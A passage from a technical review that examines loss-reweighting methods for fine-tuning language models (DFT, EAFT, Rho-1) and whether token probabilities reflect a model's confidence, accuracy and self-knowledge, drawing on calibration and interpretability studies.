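Some of this advantage may come from how the answers were sampled. Wu and colleagues sampled in proportion to the model's probabilities, which penalizes a model that spreads its probability over many tokens. DFT moved more of the training tokens into both the highest and the lowest probability ranges, so it may have produced sharper distributions as well as better reasoning. Retesting the models with the most probable token chosen at every step would help separate the two effects.

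The tokens that DFT left with the lowest probabilities were mostly connecting words and punctuation, such as "the", "let" and commas. DIT's printed examples have pauses before or after similar tokens. A model trained with DFT does not learn to predict such tokens exactly, but its mathematics scores still improved.

The rule failed when the model had to learn facts. On Natural Questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6%, while DFT lowered it to 30.1%. Facts the model does not know tend to appear as improbable tokens, which DFT gives almost no weight.

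### Separating conflict from uncertainty

DFT treats all tokens of equal probability alike, whether the model was unsure or confidently expected something else. Diao and colleagues use entropy to tell these cases apart. Their method, Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning (EAFT), multiplies each token's loss by

$$\tilde{H}_t = \frac{H_t^{\text{top-}20}}{\ln 20},$$

the entropy over the 20 most likely candidates, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. "Midnight" after "Once upon a" gets a weight of about 0.05. A reference token that is one of 20 equally likely candidates gets a weight of 1, whereas DFT would give it 0.05.

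Diao and colleagues argue that confident conflicts cause very large gradients, which overwrite the model's existing knowledge. At the logits, the gradient is only moderately larger than it would be if the model were uncertain. For "midnight", training pushes the token's logit up by 0.99 and the logit of "time" down by 0.97, which gives a gradient of length 1.39. If the remaining probability had been spread over many other tokens, the length would have been about 1. Their experiment provides stronger evidence. When they excluded from the loss all tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, the decline in general abilities nearly disappeared.

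They then fine-tuned three models, all already trained to follow instructions, on 19,000 correct mathematics solutions. The table gives average scores on three mathematics benchmarks and three general ones.

| Model and benchmarks | Before | SFT | DFT | EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 68.3 | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, general | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, mathematics | 43.8 | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 |
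| Qwen2.5-32B, general | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B, mathematics | 34.5 | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 |
| GLM4-9B, general | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

EAFT came within about a point of SFT in mathematics and kept more of the model's general abilities. For Qwen3-4B, nearly all of that advantage in general abilities comes from one Chinese test of pronoun understanding, on which SFT scored 74.5 and EAFT scored 83.7.

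EAFT also makes the model's confident mistakes harder to correct, and Diao and colleagues acknowledge that it would hinder correcting an outdated fact. RankTuner instead gives extra weight to the tokens that EAFT suppresses. According to the survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), RankTuner treats improbable tokens with low entropy as critical to learn.

Li, He and colleagues compared several of these rules under the same conditions, using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters. ProFit leaves improbable tokens out of the loss. TALR weights each token by $e^{-\ell/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is the median loss in the batch, and then normalizes the weights. Since $e^{-\ell/\tau} = p^{1/\tau}$, TALR also favors probable tokens. The table shows average scores on five mathematics benchmarks, and the last column shows the average on three code benchmarks.

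| Rule | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 10.2 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 39.7 |
| SFT | 15.5 | 21.9 | 20.0 | 45.7 |
| DFT | 32.8 | 37.5 | 34.7 | 40.0 |
| TALR | 28.2 | 35.8 | 33.9 | 40.7 |
| ProFit | 26.9 | 34.4 | 32.7 | 44.2 |
| EAFT | 14.4 | 22.7 | 19.8 | 42.1 |

In mathematics, the three rules that reduce the weight of all improbable tokens did far better than SFT, while EAFT did about as well as SFT. Confident conflicts therefore do not seem to be the main problem with these training texts. Of the five methods, SFT gave Qwen3-4B-Base the best score on code.

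### Comparing the loss with a reference model

In *Rho-1*, Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) had earlier tried to separate tokens that are hard but learnable from tokens that stay hard. They tracked each token's loss while TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, trained on 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. The loss stayed low for 51% of tokens, fell for 26%, rose for 12% and stayed high for 11%. They attribute the persistently high losses to aleatoric uncertainty. DIT would tend to select these tokens repeatedly.

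Their remedy is to train a reference model on a smaller, high-quality dataset and score each token by its excess loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta(y_t) = \mathcal{L}_\theta(y_t) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{ref}}(y_t).$$

Only the tokens with the highest excess loss contribute to the training loss. If nothing in a text reveals the writer's favourite season, the model in training and the reference model both have a high loss on "autumn", so the excess is near zero. If the reference model has learned a formula that the model in training has not, the excess is large.

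TinyLlama trained on the top 60% of tokens and the larger Mistral 7B on the top 70%. Compared with training on all tokens, average accuracy rose from 21.6% to 38.1% for TinyLlama and from 55.8% to 66.2% for Mistral. But the reference model was trained on 500 million tokens of curated and synthetic mathematics, so its scores were also higher for text resembling that data. When Lin and colleagues instead trained the reference model on the same web text and selected tokens by its loss and entropy, TinyLlama's average on six tasks rose only from 21.5% to 24.8%, so most of the larger gain probably depended on the curated data.

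### Strong and weak models

Training harder on improbable tokens may help a model that is weak in a domain and harm one that is strong in it, which would reconcile these results. A strong model's low probability for a token in a reference text is often reasonable, since the model may give another wording a higher probability, whereas a weak model's low probabilities are mostly errors. The evidence for this hypothesis is mixed.

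The best support comes from Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They studied a family of losses,

$$f_\alpha(p) = \frac{1 - p^\alpha}{\alpha},$$

for which the push on the reference token is $p^\alpha(1-p)$. As $\alpha$ approaches 0, this becomes ordinary SFT, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the same gradient as DFT. They measured a model's strength in a domain by the average probability it gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. The weakest domain consisted of puzzles with words drawn in large letters made of keyboard characters. The table shows average scores for mathematics and medicine, and the percentage of exactly correct answers for the puzzles.

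| Domain | Average token probability | Model | SFT | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.7 | 36.5 |
| Mathematics | 0.76 | Llama 3.1 8B | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| Medicine | about 0.50 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Medicine | about 0.50 | Llama 3.1 8B | 47.2 | 45.9 |
| Drawn-letter puzzles | about 0.01 | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.2 | 0.0 |
| Drawn-letter puzzles | about 0.01 | Llama 3.1 8B | 1.3 | 0.0 |

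The formula partly explains the zeros. With $\alpha = 1$, a token with a probability of 0.01 gets a hundredth of the push it gets in SFT, so the model learns very little from the tokens it most needs to learn.

The domains also differ in the quality of their reference answers. A program generated the puzzles, so their answers should be correct, whereas long mathematics solutions contain mistakes and arbitrary wording. Training on improbable tokens might hurt in mathematics because the text is noisy rather than because the model is strong. Li, Qiu and colleagues partly answer this objection. With the mathematics data held fixed, the advantage of $\alpha = 1$ over SFT grew as the Qwen2.5 models increased from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

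They also found that the least probable tenth of the training tokens accounted for much of SFT's poor performance with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. Training on only the most probable tenth beat SFT on all tokens. If DIT really amplified learning from improbable tokens, it should have hurt such a model.

Diao and colleagues' results go against the hypothesis. Their Qwen3-4B model solved 94% of GSM8K problems before fine-tuning, yet DFT scored 5.9 points below SFT in mathematics. The gap was 11.2 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. Those models were trained on a much larger model's solutions, which had correct final answers. SFT raised the 32-billion-parameter model's average by 22.7 points, so the model evidently learned from these solutions. The value of an improbable token may therefore depend on both the model's strength and whether the reference text is better than what the model would have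 written.

If DIT's pauses do amplify learning from hard tokens, its original results fit the hypothesis at first sight. On both GSM8K and AQUA-RAT, the gain over SFT shrank steadily as the SFT score rose. On GSM8K, the gain also shrank as a share of the SFT model's errors, from 9.7% for Phi-2 to 5.2% for Llama 3 and −1.0% for Phi-3 Mini, so the pattern is not explained by stronger models having fewer errors left to correct.

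However, only Phi-2's gains on the two mathematics datasets clearly exceeded the noise, so the pattern is mostly a difference between Phi-2 and the other two models. On MBPP, Llama 3 had the lowest SFT score but gained less than Phi-2. The SFT score is also only a stand-in for a model's strength, because Kim, Kim and Thorne do not report the probability each model assigned to the training text before fine-tuning.

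The later rerun of DIT on six models contradicts the hypothesis. DIT lowered the mathematics average by 3.4 points for Llama 3.2 1B, which had the lowest SFT score, and raised it by 1.6 points for Qwen3-8B, which had the highest. The rerun used about three times as many pauses, but under the hypothesis the added amplification should have helped the weak model more. If DIT instead works by removing hard predictions from direct training, strong models should benefit most. That would fit Qwen3-8B's gain, but not Phi-2's gains or Qwen3-4B's loss of 4.7 points.

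## Whether token probabilities match accuracy

DIT's first premise is that a low log-likelihood means low confidence. A probability is a useful measure of confidence only if it is related to how often the model is right. Researchers check that relation in two ways, which can give opposite results for the same model.

### Calibration and ranking

A model is calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with probability 0.8 are right, and likewise for every other probability. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $N$ predictions into bins $B_m$ by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence in each bin:

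$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 of its answers a probability of 0.9, and 48 of these (80%) are right. It gives the other 40 a probability of 0.6, and 22 of these (55%) are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is $0.6 \times 0.10 + 0.4 \times 0.05 = 0.08$.

AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An uninformative confidence score has an AUROC of 0.5, and one that separates the answers perfectly has an AUROC of 1. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). It is sensitive to both calibration and separation, and lower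 is better. The table shows all three measures for the same 100 answers under different confidence scores.

| Confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 for 60 answers, 0.6 for 40 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.202 |
| 0.8 and 0.55 for the same groups | 0 | 0.64 | 0.195 |
| 0.7 for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |

Correcting the two numbers removes the calibration error but does not change the ranking. Giving every answer a score of 0.7, the overall accuracy, also brings the ECE to zero, but that score cannot help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) warns of this weakness in ECE.

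### Why training on text produces calibration

Cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose that wherever a model gives its top candidate a probability of $q = 0.7$, that candidate comes next only 60% of the time. The part of the average loss that depends on $q$ is

$$-0.6 \ln q - 0.4 \ln(1-q),$$

which is 0.696 nats at $q = 0.7$ and 0.673 at $q = 0.6$. Lowering those probabilities would reduce the loss, and training tends to find corrections this simple.

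Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, apply the same reasoning to whole texts. Let $A$ be the set of texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability. Multiply their probabilities by a factor $s$, and rescale so that all probabilities again add up to 1. The slope of the loss at $s = 1$ is then

$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{ds}\bigg|_{s=1} = \hat{p}(A) - p(A),$$

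where $\hat{p}(A)$ is how often the model generates texts in $A$ and $p(A)$ is how often they occur in the training distribution. If the two differ, a small change in $s$ lowers the loss, so the model had not finished learning.

Calibrated token probabilities match how often people write each token, which can differ from how often the resulting statements are true. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, give the example of a sentence about a named woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A good predictor of text should give "sandwich" a high probability after "tuna", and some probability to "salad". But nearly every such sentence would be false if a model made it up. They also note that trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it, are naturally calibrated token by token but mostly generate gibberish.

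A model that has never seen a person's birthday can be perfectly calibrated by giving each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. Any date it then writes is almost certainly wrong. In this case, the low probability reflects missing knowledge, as DIT assumes.

Kalai and Vempala turned this example into a lower bound on errors for arbitrary facts, those that no rule would let a reader work out. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data estimates how much of any future text will state facts the model has not seen. A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for unseen statements. It cannot tell which of them are true, and the false ones are far more numerous. Leaving out terms that are small for large training sets, the result is

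$$\text{error rate} \gtrsim \text{share of facts seen once} - \text{miscalibration}.$$

If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model (one that has only been pretrained) to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The bound does not cover arithmetic or facts that appear often, so it has little relevance to the calculations in GSM8K. But it shows that a well-calibrated model can still make frequent factual errors.

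### Calibration over meanings

A model can also give "Paris" a low probability because it was about to write "It's Paris". Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured confidence in meanings. They sampled 50 responses to each question, grouped those that gave the same answer, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. (Semantic entropy, a related measure, captures how widely the responses spread over different meanings.)

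They prove that a model is calibrated over such groups if and only if no adjustment of its group confidences would lower its loss. Whether training finds those adjustments should depend on whether the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it writes the first token. That seems plausible when the question asks for the capital of France, but less so when it requires a long calculation. The theory covers only cross-entropy training, so it gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning.

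More than 650 experiments with Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models mostly confirmed this. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated on trivia and mathematics, and small models were about as well calibrated as large ones. When base models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they became underconfident in mathematics. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a small plurality of the samples.

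Nakkiran and colleagues tested three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with further training on pairs of better and worse answers (preference training). The third was significantly miscalibrated, more so than the other two. DIT keeps the cross-entropy loss on real tokens, so there is no theoretical reason to expect it to damage calibration as preference training does.

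### What post-training does to the probabilities

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) contains the best-known early evidence that post-training, the training that follows pretraining, harms calibration. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities for the options A to D closely matched its accuracy, but they matched it less well after reinforcement learning. Kalai and colleagues reprint the plots that show this. Calibration also differed greatly between models of that period. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

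A calculation shows why rewards can have this effect. Suppose a type of question has two plausible answers, and the first is right 60% of the time. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives the first answer a probability of 0.6. But if the model earns one point for each correct answer, sampling the answers with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 earns an average of $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$ points, while always choosing the first earns 0.60. The reward therefore pushes the probability of the first answer towards 1, although that answer is still right only 60% of the time.

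In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) measured the effect in six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They tested each instruction-tuned model with and without its chat template, the formatting that marks user and assistant turns.

| Model | Accuracy, base (%) | Accuracy, tuned with template (%) | ECE, base | ECE, tuned without template | ECE, tuned with template |
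|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8 | 69.1 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0 | 79.3 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7 | 73.0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4 | 83.2 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5 | 58.1 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0 | 74.5 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

Every model became more accurate but less well calibrated. Tuning caused most of the loss of calibration, and the template added a little. The tuned Gemma 3 4B had an expected calibration error of 0.42 at 58% accuracy, about what a model would get if it assigned 100% probability to every answer it chose.

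It is hard to say whether the newest large models are any better calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Confidence can also be misplaced when no answer is wrong. Toney-Wails and Wails (2025), in *Certain but not Probable?*, asked GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin, roll a die and make other random choices. Every response was a possible outcome, but both models answered "heads" in all ten coin flips, with a probability of about 1.0. GPT-4.1 rolled a 4 every time, with an average probability of 0.96, or 0.92 when the prompt said the die was fair. The correct value is 0.167. These probabilities describe what the model is about to write rather than the odds of the die. If a reference text reported that the die had landed on 2, GPT-4.1 would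 give that token a probability of at most a few percent, also far from 0.167.

### The same answer in different contexts

A token's probability depends on the text before it, including text that has nothing to do with the model's knowledge. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five instruction-tuned models had given to questions from four datasets and measured the probability of each answer in several contexts. They scored each answer by the geometric mean of its tokens' probabilities. The average score was 0.149 when the answer followed the question alone and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had produced it, which asked for a short guess and a confidence level.

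Kim and Kang also found that token probabilities distinguished correct from incorrect answers better in the original context, where AUROC was 0.757, than after the bare question, where it was 0.568, little better than chance. Confidence that the models stated as a number had an AUROC of 0.702, which token probability exceeded only in the original context. Most of the difference between contexts came from the wording of the instruction. The difference was smaller in base models, but Kim and Kang had to drop many of those models' responses because they did not follow the requested format.

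Stated confidence doesn't reliably match accuracy either. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models stated an average confidence of 88% but answered 79% of questions correctly. The models were most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on some easy ones. For GPT-4o and two Llama models, token probabilities were usually higher than stated confidence and slightly less well calibrated. But Michael and colleagues consider this comparison flawed because the models had reasoned in writing first. After a model writes that the answer is C, the final "C" is almost certain, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

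A model's confidence in an answer can even depend on who seems to have written it. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues moved the same answer from the user's turn to the assistant's, the probability the models assigned to it being correct rose by an average of 16 points.

Small models' token probabilities can separate their right answers from their wrong ones somewhat better than chance. Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, averaged the log-probabilities of all tokens in a response for three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.71 on MMLU-Pro and between 0.72 and 0.83 on trivia questions. Nguyen then handed the least confident responses on MMLU-Pro to a much stronger model. Handing over 40% of the questions raised accuracy from 35.8% to 55.8%. The stronger model scored 78.7%, so handing over a random 40% would have given about 53%,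 and choosing by confidence added roughly three points.

### Confidence in mathematical answers

Mathematics is the closest match to DIT's main experiments. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five models on GSM8K, GSMHard (a version with larger numbers) and a third set of word problems. They compared the average probability of the final answer's tokens with the average over the whole response, including the reasoning. They also recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which uses examples marked right or wrong to fit a never-decreasing curve from confidence to accuracy. The table gives results for two of the models.

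| Model and dataset | Accuracy (%) | ECE, final answer | ECE, whole response | ECE, final answer, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 82.4 | 0.166 | 0.053 | 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSMHard | 35.0 | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSM8K | 93.8 | 0.062 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| Qwen3 4B, GSMHard | 70.1 | 0.298 | 0.266 | 0.077 |

The Qwen model's ECE almost equals its error rate on both datasets, which implies that it assigned a probability of practically 1 to every final answer. The whole-response average looks better, and Ma and colleagues conclude that useful information builds up across the reasoning. Their plot for Llama on GSM8K supports this, since the running averages for right and wrong responses start out together and gradually separate. They add that the signal need not come from any single token.

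However, the low ECE on GSM8K may be largely a coincidence, because Llama's confidence, averaged over the whole response, happens to be close to its accuracy on that dataset. Its average confidence there must have been between 0.77 and 0.88, since it cannot differ from the accuracy by more than the ECE. If the model was overconfident throughout GSMHard, its average confidence there was about 0.81, at most 7 points lower than on GSM8K, although its accuracy was 47 points lower.

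One finding from Ma and colleagues seems to favor DIT. A geometric mean, which is more sensitive to improbable tokens than an ordinary average, often gave a lower ECE, especially on GSMHard. They take this as a sign that an answer with occasional improbable steps is more likely to be wrong. But a geometric mean is never higher than the ordinary average of the same numbers, so it would reduce overconfidence even if improbable tokens were unrelated to errors. On GSM8K, where Llama's average was already close to its accuracy, the geometric mean raised the ECE from 0.053 to 0.117.

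Recalibration worked well, often with only 50 marked examples, but the fitted curves did not transfer reliably to other models or datasets. The curve fitted to Llama on GSMHard raised Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) on GSM8K by 0.19, and the curve fitted to Qwen on GSM8K raised Llama's ECE on that dataset by 0.46. The same probability evidently corresponds to different accuracy for different models or tasks.

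### From whole answers to reference tokens

Most of these studies scored the model's own complete answers, which someone could mark right or wrong. DIT instead scores single reference tokens in the middle of a solution, which nobody can mark individually.

Kim and Kang come closest to linking the probability of reference text to the accuracy of a model's answers. In an appendix, they scored the dataset's reference answer in the same context that had produced the model's own answer. The average score was 0.273 for the reference answer, against 0.732 for the model's. The reference answer's score averaged 0.460 on questions the model had answered correctly and 0.105 on those it had got wrong. The probability of reference text is therefore some indication of whether the model knows the answer, and it ranked the model's answers slightly better than their own probabilities did (AUROC 0.783 against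 0.757).

Part of that difference is expected, because a reference that disagrees with the model's chosen answer is unlikely to have a high probability. The reference's score of 0.460 when the models were right is more informative. The models' own wording scored 0.833 in those cases, so much of the drop came from the reference wording a correct answer differently. These were short answers to factual questions, and a worked solution can be worded in far more ways.

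The calibration of next-token predictions applies more directly because it concerns text the model did not write. If a base model is calibrated on a kind of text, tokens it gives a 5% probability come next about 5% of the time. A token with a low log-likelihood was then in fact unlikely, given what the model had learned. As with "midnight", this need not mean that the model was uncertain.

If a calibrated model gives its top candidate a probability of 0.95 at every position in a 100-token reference answer, about five of the tokens will be something else. DIT would put its five pauses before those tokens, even though the model strongly favored one candidate at every position and its probabilities were correct. This happens because DIT chooses positions after the actual tokens are known. Calibration describes all predictions made with a given probability, not the subset that turned out wrong.

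DIT also needs only a ranking, so recalibrating every token's probability with the same increasing function would leave the same five tokens at the bottom. Calibration error alone is therefore not evidence for or against DIT. AUROC is closer to what DIT needs, but the published values measure ranking across answers to different questions, not across tokens within one answer. Miscalibration can affect Latent Thoughts Tuning more because its threshold is fixed, and an overconfident model would have fewer tokens below it.

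Post-training could still change DIT's ranking if it sharpens whole distributions. Suppose one token has probability 0.2 and its only alternative has 0.8, while another token is one of ten equally likely candidates, with 0.1 each. DIT would pick the second token first. If squaring the probabilities and rescaling them sharpens both distributions, the first token falls to 0.06 and the second stays at 0.1, so DIT would pick the first. Sharpening thus shifts DIT's choices towards tokens that contradict a confident prediction and away from places where several tokens are about equally likely. This would be a reason to use DIT on base models. Phi-2, the only model DIT clearly helped, is a base model, but it differs from the other two in too many ways for that to count as evidence.

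A high likelihood in reference text can also mislead, because the text already contains the earlier steps. When the model scores the "18" in the duck-egg answer, the text before it contains 9 × 2. A high probability there shows that the model can calculate 9 × 2, but not that it would have set up that multiplication itself. DIT may therefore miss places where the model would go wrong on its own.

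If the model gives GSM8K's answer marker a low probability at the start of fine-tuning, that is real miscalibration on unfamiliar text. From the second epoch on, the model has already trained on every answer it scores, so its probabilities partly reflect how well it has memorized that answer. The argument that cross-entropy produces calibration applies only to predictions included in the loss, so it does not cover those that DIT's mask removes at the selected positions.

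A more direct test of the premise would cut off reference solutions just before improbable tokens and, for comparison, just before probable tokens at similar points. The model would then finish each solution, and its final answers would be checked. If it failed more often after the cuts before improbable tokens, low likelihood would mark places where the model is liable to go wrong. If the failure rates were similar, low likelihood would mostly reflect the writer's choice of words.

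## Whether models can tell what they do not know

DIT's second premise is that low confidence means missing knowledge. One way to check it is to start from cases where a model lacks a fact and ask how far its token probabilities show this. A calibrated model that cannot choose between $k$ equally plausible continuations gives each a probability of $1/k$. Whichever one the reference text contains, the loss is

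$$-\log \frac{1}{k} = \log k.$$

An unknown birthday has a total surprisal of $\ln 365 = 5.9$ nats, but the unknown winner of a match between two teams has only 0.69. A writer's free choice among ten equally good words has a surprisal of 2.3 nats, even though the model lacks no fact there. DIT would therefore be more likely to put a pause before that word than before the winning team's name. Not knowing a fact makes a token much less likely only when there are many plausible alternatives.

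### Three tests of self-knowledge

Kim, Kim and Thorne's main source for this premise is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic. Kadavath and colleagues tested pretrained models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters in three ways.

In multiple-choice tests, the models saw the options and answered with a letter, and the probability of that letter was taken as their confidence. The largest models were well calibrated on MMLU, on the varied tasks of BIG-bench and even on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Calibration generally improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt.

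Calibration depended on the question format. It was worse when the models had to write out an option instead of its letter. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" harmed both accuracy and calibration, because even the largest model chose it too rarely. Kadavath and colleagues would not expect calibrated answers if the model could not see the options, since different wordings of the same answer would then split the probability, as they do in a worked solution.

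The second test measured P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when it is shown its own answer to a question and asked whether that answer is true or false. The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, GSM8K, Python programming and LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. With 20 examples in the prompt, the 52-billion-parameter model's P(True) was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 0.5 were right much more often than its answers in general. Without those examples, P(True) still separated right from wrong answers but was poorly calibrated. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them helped with short answers, but less with code and GSM8K. Models of every size judged answers more accurately when a smaller model had written them.

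In the third test, Kadavath and colleagues trained the model to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, from the question alone. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. If 20 were right, they put the question in the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know", so the best prediction was 2/3. They added an output to the model for this prediction and fine-tuned the whole model. The table shows how well the 52-billion-parameter version did after training on trivia alone and after training on every task except GSM8K.

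| Task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, all but GSM8K | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, all but GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The model's ranking of questions sometimes transferred to a new task when its probabilities did not. After trivia training, it separated the arithmetic questions it could answer from the others very well, but its Brier score was more than four times as high as after training on arithmetic. On LAMBADA it gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always predicting 0.5. On GSM8K, the benchmark closest to DIT's experiments, the trivia-trained model ranked questions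 only moderately better than chance. Training on more tasks improved the ranking on GSM8K but turned underconfidence into overconfidence.

P(IK) might measure how hard a question is for any model rather than what a particular model knows. To separate the two, Kadavath and colleagues trained predictors for two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had learned from different text, and compared P(IK) on trivia questions that only one of the models answered correctly. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the 650 questions that only A got right and 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. Model B's average was 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. The predictors therefore capture some information specific to each model, but the difference in average P(IK) is only about 0.06.

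P(IK) also changes with the context. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt raised this to 78%, although Kadavath and colleagues had trained the predictor only on questions without added context.

### What the citation supports

The first of these three measures is the probability of a letter chosen from a visible list, the second is the model's assessment of a finished answer, and the third comes from an output that ordinary language models do not have. None of them is the log-likelihood of an arbitrary token.

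In an appendix to the paper, Kadavath and colleagues tested something closer to DIT. They averaged the loss over all tokens of the model's own most likely answer. On TriviaQA, this average tended to be lower for correct answers, and on HumanEval the model did poorly on all the problems where the average was high. Improbable tokens in a model's own answer are therefore some evidence that the model does not know the answer.

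They also sampled 200 answers $A$ to each question $Q$ and estimated the entropy of the answers,

$$H(A \mid Q) = \mathbb{E}_{A}\Big[-\sum_{i} \log P(a_i \mid Q, a_{<i})\Big],$$

which is the expected total loss over the tokens $a_i$ of an answer. This also had some predictive power. On HumanEval, however, it became less informative as the models grew, because larger models often wrote many different programs that were all correct. Kadavath and colleagues concluded that entropy is not a robust measure of whether a model knows an answer, especially for larger models. Worked mathematics solutions also allow many correct wordings, so this conclusion counts against DIT's premise.

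The paper does show that models contain usable information about what they can answer, and that a suitable prompt or extra training can bring it out. The P(IK) output, which is the model's predicted chance of success, exists at every token position, so a method could insert pauses wherever it is low. Kadavath and colleagues trained this output only at the ends of questions, so the method would first need labels for positions inside an answer.

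Later work has also found that models need training to report their confidence well. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, had models state a confidence $c$ after each answer and trained them with a version of the Brier score. If an answer has a probability $\eta$ of being right, the expected score is

$$\eta(1-c)^2 + (1-\eta)c^2 = (c-\eta)^2 + \eta(1-\eta),$$

which is lowest when $c = \eta$. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, and tested them on that dataset and four others. The average calibration error of stated confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for Llama, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen.

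Transfer was again uneven. Llama's error fell from 0.48 to 0.04 on HotpotQA but only from 0.19 to 0.13 on GSM8K, and Qwen's error on GSM8K stayed at 0.13.

### Features for known and unknown names

A model may also represent its ignorance internally without showing it in its answer. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such representations in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

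They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a model's internal vector $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set:

$$\mathbf{x} \approx \mathbf{b} + \sum_j a_j(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

Most of the weights $a_j$ are zero for any given vector. A feature is a direction that becomes active on one recognizable kind of text. Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature by how much more often it was active on the last token of known names than of unknown ones, or the reverse. Some features separated known from unknown names for all four types of entity, and the best were in the middle layers. The "unknown" feature was active on "Wilson Brown", a made-up player, and on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". It was also active more often on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

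To test whether these features affect behavior, they steered the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to its internal vectors:

$$\mathbf{x}^{\text{new}} = \mathbf{x} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}_j.$$

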